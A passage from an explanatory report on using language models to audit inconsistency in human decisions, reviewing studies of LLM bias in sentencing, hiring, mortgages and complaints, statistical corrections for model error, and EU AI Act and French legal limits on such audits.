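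Not every such effect is prejudice. The level of the court had one of the most consistent effects, but higher courts hear more serious cases, so a model may infer from the court's name that the crime was worse. That inference would be sensible when forecasting a sentence, but in an audit the sentence should depend on the facts of the crime.

Neither newer nor larger models were less biased. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and didn't reason step by step, though the one DeepSeek reasoning model in the study did no better. The models' sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, so the models would be a poor standard for judging individual sentences even if they were unbiased.

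### Precedent, sympathy and prestige

A model can also differ from human judges by following the law more strictly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times.

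When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it about 40% of the time. Across all four versions, GPT-4o responded to the precedent and not to sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. The judges' results are imprecise because there were only about eight judges per version. Law students in a similar experiment behaved more like GPT-4o.

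An audit that used GPT-4o as a second judge would therefore flag many of the judges' rulings for the sympathetic defendant. Whether those rulings were mistakes depends on one's view of a judge's role. Posner and Saran argue that a judge's willingness to depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome can be a strength, and the precedent in this case wasn't binding.

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with newer models, and the results varied. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was unaffected by how sympathetic the defendant was, while Meta's Llama 4 Scout was harsher on the unsympathetic defendant. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was too, but only at one of two randomness settings. At the other, it tended to rule against the precedent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic defendant at one setting. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the signs of sympathy because it was given only summaries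 of the longest documents. But they also report that those signs appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

GPT-4o also predicted the judges' decisions poorly. When asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth, even though real judges had divided quite differently across the versions.

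Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models for two common human biases. The virtuous victim effect is the tendency to see people as more moral because someone has harmed them. The halo effect is the tendency to let one impressive trait, such as prestige, influence unrelated judgements. Liu gave short invented scenarios to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking), aiming for ten usable answers to each scenario.

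The virtuous victim effect was generally stronger in the models than in people. On a nine-point scale, the models rated a student's character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher if a classmate had broken her iPad, compared with 0.5 points in an earlier experiment with people. The halo effect was mostly weaker in the models. In a discrimination case, they awarded employees 1.6 to 3.1 times as much if the employer was prestigious, compared with about three times in human decisions. (Some of the increase may not be bias, since a model could reasonably assume that staff at a prestigious firm had lost higher salaries.) An expert witness's university also affected the models less than it affected people.

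Several of these comparisons are weak. The human figures come from other studies with different scenarios. In a scenario about assault, ChatGPT 5 Instant gave the woman the maximum score even in the version where nobody harmed her, so her score could not rise to show a virtuous victim effect. Three of the five models gave no usable answer about the victim who had never consented. An auditor using such a model could lose many sexual offence files, and the remaining ones might not be typical.

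Results also varied widely between runs. Gemini's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million. An auditor who ran that case only once could reach almost any conclusion about whether a court's award was out of line.

Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, found that models also differ in how they treat mothers and fathers. They gave four models a Czech divorce case and asked how the parents should divide the children's time. When the father had been violent towards his wife, GPT-5 nano gave him an average of 2% of the time, but when the mother had been violent, it gave her 22%. The parents' circumstances also differed, so the researchers repeated the case with the labels "Parent1" and "Parent2" in place of names. The parent in the father's position then got 15% and the one in the mother's position 5%. This suggests that the names mattered,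 but each average comes from only about 20 highly variable answers, and violence was one of nine parental problems in the study. The researchers present the results as preliminary.

### Hiring: bias in the unusual direction

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the fictitious applications of Kline and colleagues to test 14 language models. They created about 24,000 pairs of applicants for real US job advertisements, again with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name per pair. The model had to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview. Another set of pairs compared men with women.

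The table shows some of the gaps in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured white or male applicants, and an asterisk marks a gap that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | −5.80* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37* | −0.03 |
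| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67* | −0.18* |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Only the oldest model favoured white and male applicants. Each of the 13 later models either favoured Black applicants or showed no significant racial gap. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, at 3.01 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5.1 also favoured Black applicants, by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

Gao and colleagues think the reversal came from changes in how companies train their models to behave well. That is plausible, but only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, so the study can't show that models of that time generally favoured white applicants. Newer models aren't all neutral either, although GPT-5.4-mini was.

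Other research has found a similar pattern for gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred female candidates across 70 professions. It also cites conflicting findings and suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the researcher words the task.

These leanings are about as large as the human bias an auditor would look for, such as the 2.1-point gap in favour of white names that Kline and colleagues found among US employers. If models and employers judged the same applicants, an audit with GPT-3.5-turbo would measure a gap of about zero, while one with Llama-3.1-8B would measure about 5 points.

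A small average gap can also hide many individual reversals. Llama-3.1-8B's answer changed with the name in 15% of pairs. About 2,180 of those changes favoured the Black applicant and 1,460 the white one, so they mostly cancelled out in the average. Gemma-4-31B's answer changed in only 2% of pairs.

### Mortgages: the same model leans the other way

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real US mortgage applications that lenders had refused. Each application came from a neighbourhood with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The researchers made a copy of each with the same applicant and loan but the details of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The prompt gave the neighbourhood's percentage of minority residents and relative income.

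Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gaps. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the copies. A finance-specialised version of Llama also had large gaps, and Qwen2.5-7B had smaller ones. The paired neighbourhoods could differ slightly in income, but this is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

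Llama-3.1-8B showed the strongest preference for Black applicants in the hiring study and the strongest bias against minority neighbourhoods in the mortgage study. An auditor who has tested a model on one kind of decision can't assume that its bias will be the same, or even in the same direction, on another.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at almost the same rate. But when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons for refusing the minority-neighbourhood version. Comparing only its decisions would have missed this. An auditor who uses a model to list the faults in each loan file should check whether the list gets longer when only the neighbourhood changes.

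Telling the models to be fair didn't reliably help. Agarwal and colleagues tried three additional instructions, including an explicit one that neighbourhood demographics must not influence the decision, and some of them widened the gap.

A model can treat people equally in such tests and still be useless for an audit. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3-12B pairs of mortgage applications with typically Black and white names. The version without instruction training approved every application, whatever the credit risk, so it would pass any counterfactual test of its decisions. A good test therefore also changes facts that ought to matter and checks that the model responds.

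### Same complaint, different wording

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, November 2026) combined both kinds of check in a study of US consumer finance complaints. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, imitating people of different ages, places, levels of education and social status. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini and a third system, Jev, then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Jev gives a probability for each remedy instead of writing an answer.

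On 1,000 held-out complaints, the systems treated those written in older, college-educated and higher-status styles slightly more generously, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded 0.5 percentage points. Changing the strength of the evidence had 49 to 387 times as much effect as the largest style gap, so the gaps weren't small simply because the systems were insensitive to the text.

Individual decisions were less stable than those averages suggest. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% with GPT-5-mini and about 3% with Jev. For 23% of complaints, GPT-5-mini did not make the same decision about money on every version. It was less stable than the older GPT-4o-mini, but each of these two models judged its own set of rewrites, which may explain part of the difference.

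Most of this instability had little to do with social groups. Priest estimates that the effects of the imitated person explain only 1.6% of the variation in Jev's probabilities between versions of the same complaint. Most of the rest came from the version's wording and from which model had written it. In an audit, this works like occasion noise, because the model may flag a file over a phrase that nobody thought important.

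Some rewrites changed the facts, so Priest had two other models compare the rewrites with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites, and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. Both caught at least 98% of the changes Priest had planted, but on the ordinary rewrites they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.16. So even two strong models can differ a lot on subtle points when they are only comparing texts. Excluding the rewrites that either model had flagged hardly reduced the instability.

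Priest then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's gaps for education and social status by about 90%, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps. Neither system's individual decisions became clearly more stable. An auditor who standardises files this way needs to repeat the bias tests afterwards with the model that will do the audit.

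Wording can also favour people with better lawyers. Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found that the quality of legal argument swayed every major model they tested, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*. Private lawyers say more at California parole hearings, so a model that reads the transcripts as a second judge might rate their clients' cases more highly and flag more of the decisions to refuse them parole.

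### What repetition and polling can remove

Rerunning the same file can make a model look more stable than it is. NTU Singapore's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* summarises a 2025 study by Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, which found that language models are much more consistent than people when deciding identical cases. But the models often reacted more sharply than people to small changes in a case. An auditor should therefore test a model on reworded files as well as repeated ones.

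Averaging several runs reduces random variation in a model's answers, but it doesn't remove a bias that is present in every run. Suppose a model adds three months to the sentences of rural defendants, and its answers also vary randomly with a standard deviation of six months. Averaging 100 runs cuts the standard deviation to 0.6 months but leaves the three extra months.

Running each file several times can at least make a bias easier to see. Hu and colleagues found fewer significant biases at a higher randomness setting, probably because random variation hid some of them. An auditor who turns up the randomness and runs each file once could wrongly conclude that the model is fair.

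Averaging also reduces only the effects of whatever varies between runs. Priest had Jev judge each complaint with the possible remedies listed in all six orders. Averaging the results reduced disagreement between differently worded versions of the same complaint only from 3.3% to 3.2%, because each version's wording stayed the same across the six orders.

Polling several models removes less error when the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that they often do. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

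Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared 450 of the ratings with human ones. The models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.65, even between models from different companies. If k models have equally large errors with correlation ρ, then

error variance of their average = error variance of one model × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.65, averaging 20 models cuts the variance by a third and the typical error by only 18%. An unlimited number of models would cut the typical error by 19%. The true correlation may be lower, because Kim and colleagues measured every model's error against the same human rating. If the person rated a résumé too harshly, all 20 models would seem to have made the same mistake.

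More accurate models had more similar errors, so an auditor who picks the best models from several companies may get models that make similar mistakes. In the hiring study, all 13 of the later models favored Black applicants, though for four of them the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. A poll of those models would therefore favor Black applicants too.

Disagreement between models is useful because it identifies files where the result depends on the choice of model, which a person should review. Agreement between models is much weaker evidence that a result is right.

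### Correcting reading errors with a hand-checked sample

For a model that only extracts facts, an auditor can measure the errors and correct the averages. People read a random sample of each group's files, and the auditor calculates

corrected share = model's share in all files + average of (human reading − model reading) in the sample

Each reading is 1 if the file records remorse and 0 if it doesn't. In the parole example, the model found remorse in 40% of group A's files and 30% of group B's. Suppose people check 200 files from each group. In group A, the model missed remorse in six files and wrongly found it in six others, so the correction is zero. In group B, it missed remorse in 20 files and wrongly found it in four, a net undercount of 16 files in 200, so the correction adds 8 percentage points. The corrected shares are 40% and 38%, so the gap falls from 10 points to 2.

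The auditor has to calculate the correction separately for each group, because pooling the two samples would add 4 points to both shares and leave the gap at 10 points.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026; not the Chen and colleagues who studied Chinese loan officers) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that it gives the right answer on average, however inaccurate the model is. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that this works because the sample is random, so the model's average error in the sample is expected to equal its average error in the full set of files. The correction estimates that error and cancels it.

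The method rests on several assumptions:

- The checked files must be a random sample of each group's files. Flagged files won't do, and neither will whichever transcripts are easiest to read.
- The human readings must be right. If the readers also miss remorse that comes through an interpreter, the correction will leave that error in place. This is a real concern, since some of the human labels in Hong's parole data were wrong. Readers should work without seeing the model's answer.
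- The same model and prompt must process every file. If the provider updates the model halfway through, the sample has to cover both versions.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because it comes from a small sample. For each group,

standard error² = p(1 − p)/n + s²/m

where p is the model's share, n is the number of files it read, m is the number that people checked and s² is the variance of the human-minus-model differences. For the gap between two groups, the auditor adds the two results and takes the square root.

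If the model read 10,000 files per group, the uncorrected gap is 10 points, with a 95% margin of error of 1.3 points that doesn't account for the model's reading errors. The corrected gap is 2 points with a margin of about 6, so the real gap could plausibly be from 8 points in one direction to 4 in the other. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,900 hand-checked files per group.

The model's readings still help, since the margin would be nearly 10 points with only the 200 hand-checked files per group. But a very inaccurate model can make the corrected estimate less precise than one based on the human readings alone. Chen and colleagues describe a refinement that gives the model's readings less weight when they are less informative.

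Auditors usually put the extracted facts into a regression rather than just averaging them. In tests reported in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), regressions on uncorrected model readings carried a 30% to 38% risk of finding an effect that didn't exist, compared with the intended 5%. Mixing some human readings in with the model's didn't solve the problem. One correction method brought the rate down to about 5% with as few as 100 human readings. With 1,000, using only the human readings gave the best balance between false findings and missed ones. An auditor who can get that many should compare the two approaches before relying on the model. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) points to design-based supervised learning, a related method that extends the correction to regressions.

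Little direct evidence exists on whether models misread one group's case records more often than another's. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) ran 21 tests for differences in a model's error rate between groups, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. In one dataset, though, the model disagreed with 38% of Black raters' labels and with 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups. These groups are of people who labeled the texts, not people the texts describe, so an auditor of parole or loan files would still need to check whether the model's error rate varies with the group of the person in the file.

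The correction fixes averages but can't show which of group B's unchecked files the model misread, so someone still has to read a file before acting on a flag. The method also doesn't extend easily to a model that acts as a second judge, because a reader can settle whether a candidate expressed remorse but not whether the board should have released him. An auditor could have a panel of people decide a random sample of cases and correct the model's average towards theirs, but the result would include any prejudice the panel shared.

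## Legal rules and safeguards for audits

An audit model that misreads files can do harm once a court or school acts on its flags. The European Union's AI Act covers many of the decisions that inconsistency audits examine. The Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as grading students, selecting job applicants, scoring people's credit and helping judges interpret and apply the law (European Commission, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). An audit tool in one of these areas may also count as high-risk, even if it only checks decisions people have already made.

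High-risk systems are legal, but their providers (the organisations that develop them or put them on the market) must meet requirements, including ones on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. Adding a human reviewer doesn't stop a system from being classified as high-risk, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. A provider needs an exemption to avoid the requirements.

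### The exemption for checking past decisions

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts a system from high-risk classification if it meets any one of four conditions and doesn't profile people. Point (c), the condition closest to an inconsistency audit, covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions or departures from those patterns. The provider must not intend the system to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The Act gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading.

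According to the guidelines, point (c) allows a system a bigger role than the other three conditions do, because the system's comparison may lead a person to review and change a decision. Three limits apply. The original assessment must be complete. The system may compare it with earlier decisions, but must not infer criteria from those decisions and propose a new assessment. Finally, the system must explain the discrepancy as well as flag it, because the reviewer has to consider both the flag and everything that went into the original decision.

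A nearest-neighbour tool that shows a reviewer ten similar files with a different outcome fits these limits well. It is less clear whether a predictor fits, because it learns from past decisions which facts matter. If it only ranks decisions by how surprising they are, a provider could argue that it proposes no outcome, but displaying "expected sentence: 12 months" does propose one. A language model that acts as a second judge reaches its own decision on each file and needn't look at past decisions, so it probably falls outside point (c), even if its disagreements only trigger a human review.

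Point (b) covers systems that improve the result of completed human work. The guidelines say this can include quality checks that flag errors or contradictions in finished work, but the improvement should not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. A tool that finds mistakes a marker overlooked would meet that condition only if the mistakes made no difference to the student.

A model that only extracts facts may be exempt under point (a), which covers narrow procedural tasks, since the Act's examples include turning unstructured data into structured data. Recording the date of a prisoner's last disciplinary write-up fits that description, but recording whether the prisoner showed remorse is closer to a value judgement, which the guidelines exclude. The provider also can't split an audit tool into exempt pieces, because the guidelines treat the whole tool as one system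 if the extracted facts feed a component that influences individual decisions.

The table shows how the European Commission would classify several tools.

| What the tool does | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flags changes in an instructor's grading | Exempt under (c) | A person investigates and decides whether to change any grades |
| Reviews an admissions committee's past decisions | Exempt under (c) | It checks quality and doesn't make decisions |
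| Audits completed hiring decisions | Exempt under (c) | The data are anonymised |
| Looks for deviations in hiring while evaluating the recruiters | High-risk | It profiles the recruiters |
| Lists facts that a draft judgment doesn't address | Exempt under (b) | It doesn't suggest how to resolve them |
| Suggests text for a judgment from the outcomes of similar cases | High-risk | It may influence the outcome |
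| Flags benefit applications for investigation | High-risk | The flag affects access to the benefit |

### A teacher who is always harsh

The grading example shows how limited an exempt tool's findings can be. In the European Commission's education version, an instructor who has consistently given high grades for an assignment suddenly gives low grades to students who completed it in the same way. The tool flags the change, and a human assessor investigates.

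This design can detect occasion noise or a gradual drift in standards, but it can't detect level noise. Suppose one teacher gives an average of 55 marks for work that colleagues would give 65. The tool compares the teacher only with their own past marking, so it doesn't flag the low marks. If the teacher attends a training course and starts giving 65, the tool flags the change even though it is an improvement.

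The wording of point (c) does not limit the comparison to one person's past decisions. The admissions example covers a whole committee, and in another example in the guidelines, a public authority compares its officials' completed decisions with past patterns in similar cases. A school could therefore argue that its tool may compare each teacher with colleagues. But a tool that ranks named teachers by harshness looks much more like an evaluation of their work, and it could lose the exemption as a result. The exemption is safest for a tool that compares each teacher only with their own past decisions, although that design finds the fewest inconsistencies.

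The European Commission also says that the grading tool is not meant to influence a completed assessment, although the assessor may change grades after seeing its flags. Suppose a tool flags 40 of 1,000 grades, and an assessor rereads those 40 scripts and changes ten grades. Nobody would have changed them without the tool, so it influenced the results. The text of the Act fits this case better than the Commission's example does, because it allows influence that comes through proper human review. Compliance with that condition therefore depends on the quality of the review, since an assessor who accepts nearly every flag after a glance at the script is letting the software change the grades.

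The European Commission's treatment of welfare benefits makes it harder to argue that a tool that flags finished grades for review is not high-risk. In its *Essential Services* examples, the Commission classifies a tool that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even though a case handler investigates each one, because the flag decides who faces further scrutiny, delay or refusal. A flag on a finished grade also decides who faces further scrutiny. The timing differs in a way that matters, since a student already has a grade while an applicant may be waiting for money, but it matters less if the reviewer can take the grade away.

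### When an audit profiles people

Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or performance at work. A system on the high-risk list that profiles people can't use any of the four exemptions.

An inconsistency audit may count as profiling if it checks whether a particular recruiter is unusually strict, because that evaluates the recruiter's work. In the guidelines' example, a company uses a tool to look for departures from its past hiring patterns before recruitment is complete, and the tool also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The guidelines classify this as profiling, but they don't settle whether the same would be true of a tool that compared only the recruiters' decisions and used no other information about them.

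The grading tool follows individual instructors over time, which arguably evaluates their performance, but the guidelines exempt it without discussing this. The public authority's tool is also exempt from the profiling rule, but in that example it doesn't evaluate staff performance, such as for annual appraisals. A cautious provider would conclude that the intended use of the results matters as much as how they are calculated.

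The exempt hiring audit avoids the problem through anonymity. According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, it analyses CV scores, interview notes and hiring outcomes for bias or inconsistency, but doesn't assess identifiable recruiters or applicants. It could show that similar applicants got different answers, but to tell whether the recruiter explains the difference, an auditor has to know which decisions came from the same recruiter. Replacing names with codes would preserve that information, but data protection law generally still treats coded records as personal data if someone can link the codes back to people.

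Audits can also profile the people in the files. A parole audit evaluates the candidates when it estimates how dangerous each one is, even if it does not assess the commissioners.

These rules don't apply to some audits because the decisions being examined aren't on the high-risk list. The list covers assessing the creditworthiness of people but not of companies, so Voboril's prototype for checking corporate loan files at Erste Bank would probably fall outside it. A similar tool for mortgages would need more careful analysis.

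### Tools that check a draft judgment

A judge can still change a draft, so the decision isn't complete in the sense that point (c) requires. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* relies on point (b) instead. In its examples, a tool compares the draft with the case file and lists factual questions that the draft doesn't seem to address. The tool stays exempt as long as it doesn't assess credibility, work out what happened or suggest an answer.

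This is a sensible limit, because telling a judge that similar defendants who confessed got 12 months gives the judge a number to stay close to, as the expected sentences did for Shanghai prosecutors. A reminder that the draft never mentions the defendant's confession still leaves the judge to decide how much the confession should matter.

The Commission treats as high-risk a system that groups similar cases, searches earlier decisions for patterns of reasoning and suggests text based on their outcomes. Some Chinese courts use alerts that warn when a draft departs from earlier rulings and propose a correction. The Commission would probably treat such alerts the same way, because they arrive before the decision is final and suggest an outcome.

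The examples on justice don't include a tool that audits past judgments. Such a tool might not be on the high-risk list, because the relevant entry covers systems that assist a judicial authority with facts and law, and an audit of closed cases doesn't obviously do that. The entry also applies only to systems intended for judicial authorities or others acting on their behalf. Under the guidelines, tools for the parties' lawyers fall outside it, so a European version of Redo.io, the platform for defence lawyers, would not be high-risk under this entry. The same software could face heavier duties if a court commissioned it to reconsider the court's own cases.

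### Not yet final, and not yet in force

The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, the consultation closed on 23 July and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version won't be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm expects national regulators to follow the Commission's reading.

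The rules for the listed high-risk uses don't apply yet either. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 6(3) starts to apply on the same day. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that European standards bodies had by then published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

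The EU AI Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A state school or a court could therefore use an older high-risk tool that doesn't meet the rules for two years and eight months after they start to apply.

The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies. Before releasing an exempt system, the provider must document why the system qualifies and why it doesn't profile anyone, and register it in an EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this registration in the 2026 amendment, but the European Parliament and Council kept a simpler version, calling registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

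The simplification removed two items from the entry, the list of countries where the system is available and the provider's short summary of why the system isn't high-risk. The entry still names the condition the provider relies on, so a student could learn that a grading tool's provider claims it detects deviations from past patterns, but not why the provider thinks it avoids profiling. Regulators can demand the full assessment, reclassify a system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

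### France's ban on profiling judges

A French law of March 2019 forbids reusing the identity data of judges and court registry staff with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

France banned the profiling of individual judges when the government was preparing to put court decisions online in large numbers. People had already begun to compare judges. In 2016, the lawyer Michaël Benesty published figures showing that individual administrative judges differed widely in how often they rejected appeals against expulsion orders. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban in March 2019, reasoning that profiling could lead people to choose their court or judge strategically, which would distort the working of the courts. The ban was still in force in 2025.

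The law may prohibit the central comparison in an inconsistency audit, which groups decisions by the judge who made them. Replacing each judge's name with a code may not solve the problem, because someone has to use the names to assign the codes, and the purpose is still to compare judges. Researchers can still compare courts or study how sentences vary with the facts of a case.

Supporters of the ban have a good argument that it protects judicial independence. A judge who expects to appear in a league table has a reason to move towards the average, whatever the case deserves. Named statistics can also be wrong about individuals. French courts often decide in panels and publish a single judgment without dissents, so a judge may be blamed for a ruling they voted against. Auerbach and Sobel's work on US asylum judges partly supports this concern, since crude grant rates exaggerated the inconsistency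 in Washington.

But the same work found that the crude rates were mostly right about the outliers in New York. If a claimant's chances depend heavily on the judge, the public has a strong interest in knowing. Even under a ban, lawyers who appear in the same court every week learn which judges are strict, and their clients benefit, while someone without a lawyer has no way to find out.

An immigration lawyer in Canada used Rehaag's statistics on requests to delay deportation to get a judge to withdraw from a case, a use of such data that France has given up. The French Constitutional Council might see this as the strategic choice of judge that it feared, but for the lawyer's client it was a chance of a fairer hearing.

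Audits may produce unreliable statistics, which justifies requiring fair comparisons and enough cases. These requirements are much narrower than a criminal ban. The worry that audits may pressure judges to conform is harder to address, and it is a reason to control who sees results about named judges.

### Getting the data in California

An institution can also block an audit by withholding one column of data. California's corrections department refused to give researchers working on the Recon Approach the race and ethnicity of parole candidates. The researchers sued under the state's public records law with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and a state court ordered the department to release the data.

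Without the race data, nobody outside the department could have run Hong's later comparisons of Black and white candidates, so the department could have kept saying that no one had shown a disparity.

Parole transcripts discuss crimes, victims and mental health, and a list of names with each person's race attached can do harm. A department can reduce these privacy risks by limiting who may use the data and what they may publish, without withholding it from researchers altogether.

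European law makes it easier to use sensitive data to look for bias in software than in people. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added to the AI Act in 2026, allows organisations to process sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in AI systems. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

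An auditor could plausibly rely on Article 4a to test whether an audit model misreads one ethnic group's files more often than another's. Because the article is about bias in AI, testing whether the human decision-makers treated the groups differently would probably need a separate legal basis, even if the test used the same files. Article 4a also forbids passing the data to other parties, so it is poorly suited to outside researchers.

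### Who commissions the audit, and who sees the names

An institution that commissions its own audit can choose the auditor, limit the records and withhold an embarrassing report. The risk is real. A California parole official tried to have a researcher removed from the Recon team. An inspectorate, a legislature or an ombudsman has less to lose from the results. If the institution commissions the audit itself, the contract should give the auditor the right to publish and to choose the staff.

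Before seeing any outcomes, the auditor also needs to write down which cases count as similar and how large a gap to flag. Otherwise, an auditor who wants to please the client can try several definitions and report the one that makes the institution look consistent, and a critic can choose one that makes it look inconsistent.

Results about named people need tighter control than results about the institution. One workable arrangement has several levels of access:

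- The public sees how widely decisions vary, for instance that 14 of 52 parole commissioners had grant rates outside the range that chance would explain, but not which 14.
- Each decision-maker sees their own results next to the anonymous spread of their colleagues' results.
- A body with the power to reopen cases sees the names, because it can't help the people affected without knowing which decisions to reread.
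- Line managers don't get the results for use in appraisals or promotions.

The last rule protects the audit as well as the staff. If a commissioner's career depends on looking typical, the easiest response is to copy the typical decision. Later audits will then find less disagreement, whether or not the decisions have improved. In the EU, the rule would also help a provider argue that its tool doesn't profile staff.

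Under this arrangement, a prisoner refused by an extreme commissioner may never learn that the commissioner was extreme. If the reviewing body does nothing within a fixed period, the case for telling the prisoner becomes much stronger.

Outside researchers need enough data to check the audit. At a minimum, they need both favourable and unfavourable decisions, the date and place of each decision, and a code for each decision-maker that stays the same across cases. Hong's reshuffling test used little more than that. If the files are too sensitive to copy, researchers can work on the institution's secure computers.

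### Telling the people affected

Reviewing a decision can help or harm the person it affects. A prisoner who was refused release can only gain from a review, but one who was granted release could lose it. The person should know about the review in either case, and nobody should lose a favourable decision without a chance to respond.

Systems that qualify for the EU AI Act's exemption are free of its duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to tell people that such a system is helping to make decisions about them. Under the Act alone, a student whose grade fell after a review might never learn that software had picked out their exam script for review. Exam rules or data protection law may still require the school to tell them.

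An institution could avoid the worst surprises by letting reviews change decisions only in the person's favour. This introduces a bias, though it may be small. Suppose 1,000 scripts include 50 with a mark one point too low and 50 with a mark one point too high. If reviewers correct only the low ones, the average mark ends up 0.05 points too high, but the mean squared error halves, from 0.1 to 0.05. When university places are limited, however, students whose marks stay too high still take places from others.

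People also need a way to ask for a review when the software hasn't flagged their case, because it can find only the anomalies its data can show. If an institution treats the absence of a flag as proof that a decision was sound, the audit will make appeals harder for people whose cases it missed.

### Counting the errors, including the missed ones

If an institution publishes only the number of mistakes its tool found, the tool looks useful, but readers can't tell how many mistakes it missed. To estimate that number, reviewers also have to read some unflagged cases, as the Recon Approach recommends.

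Suppose a tool flags 500 of 10,000 decisions, and reviewers reverse 60 of them, or 12%. They also read 400 randomly chosen decisions from the other 9,500 and reverse 12, or 3%. If that rate holds for all the unflagged decisions, about 285 of them deserve reversal. The tool would then have flagged 60 of an estimated 345 such decisions, or 17%. Because the random sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 32%.

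A published report should give these numbers separately for different groups of people, because a tool can find most of the bad decisions about one group and few about another. It should also state the accuracy of each extracted fact and how often the model changes its answer when someone rewords a file without changing the facts.

A two-stage review can keep reviewers unaware at first of which files the tool flagged and still follow the EU guidelines, which say that the reviewer should consider the tool's result together with the evidence. The reviewer first reads the file without knowing whether the tool flagged it, and records a decision. The reviewer then sees the flag and the tool's explanation, and may change the decision but must give a reason for any change. Comparing the two decisions also shows how much the tool sways reviewers. If their first decisions often disagree with the flag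 but their final decisions almost never do, the human review isn't working.

In the example above, adding a random sample to the flagged files increases the number of files to read from 500 to 900. An institution can use a smaller sample each year and combine the results over several years, as long as the tool and the rules stay the same.

### Better decisions, or just more alike?

Many institutions would rather use an audit to give feedback than to reopen cases. A marker who learns that colleagues give five marks more on average may start marking more generously, and a judge who sees the usual range of sentences may move closer to it. Such feedback will probably increase agreement between decision-makers, but it may not make their decisions more accurate.

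For decisions on a scale, moving towards the average does help overall. Suppose three markers give the same essay 12, 14 and 16 marks, and the correct mark is 13. The average is one mark too high, and the mean squared error is 3.67. If feedback moves each marker halfway to the average, the marks become 13, 14 and 15, and the error falls to 1.67. If they all give 14, it falls to 1. The remaining error comes from the markers' shared bias, which agreement does not remove.

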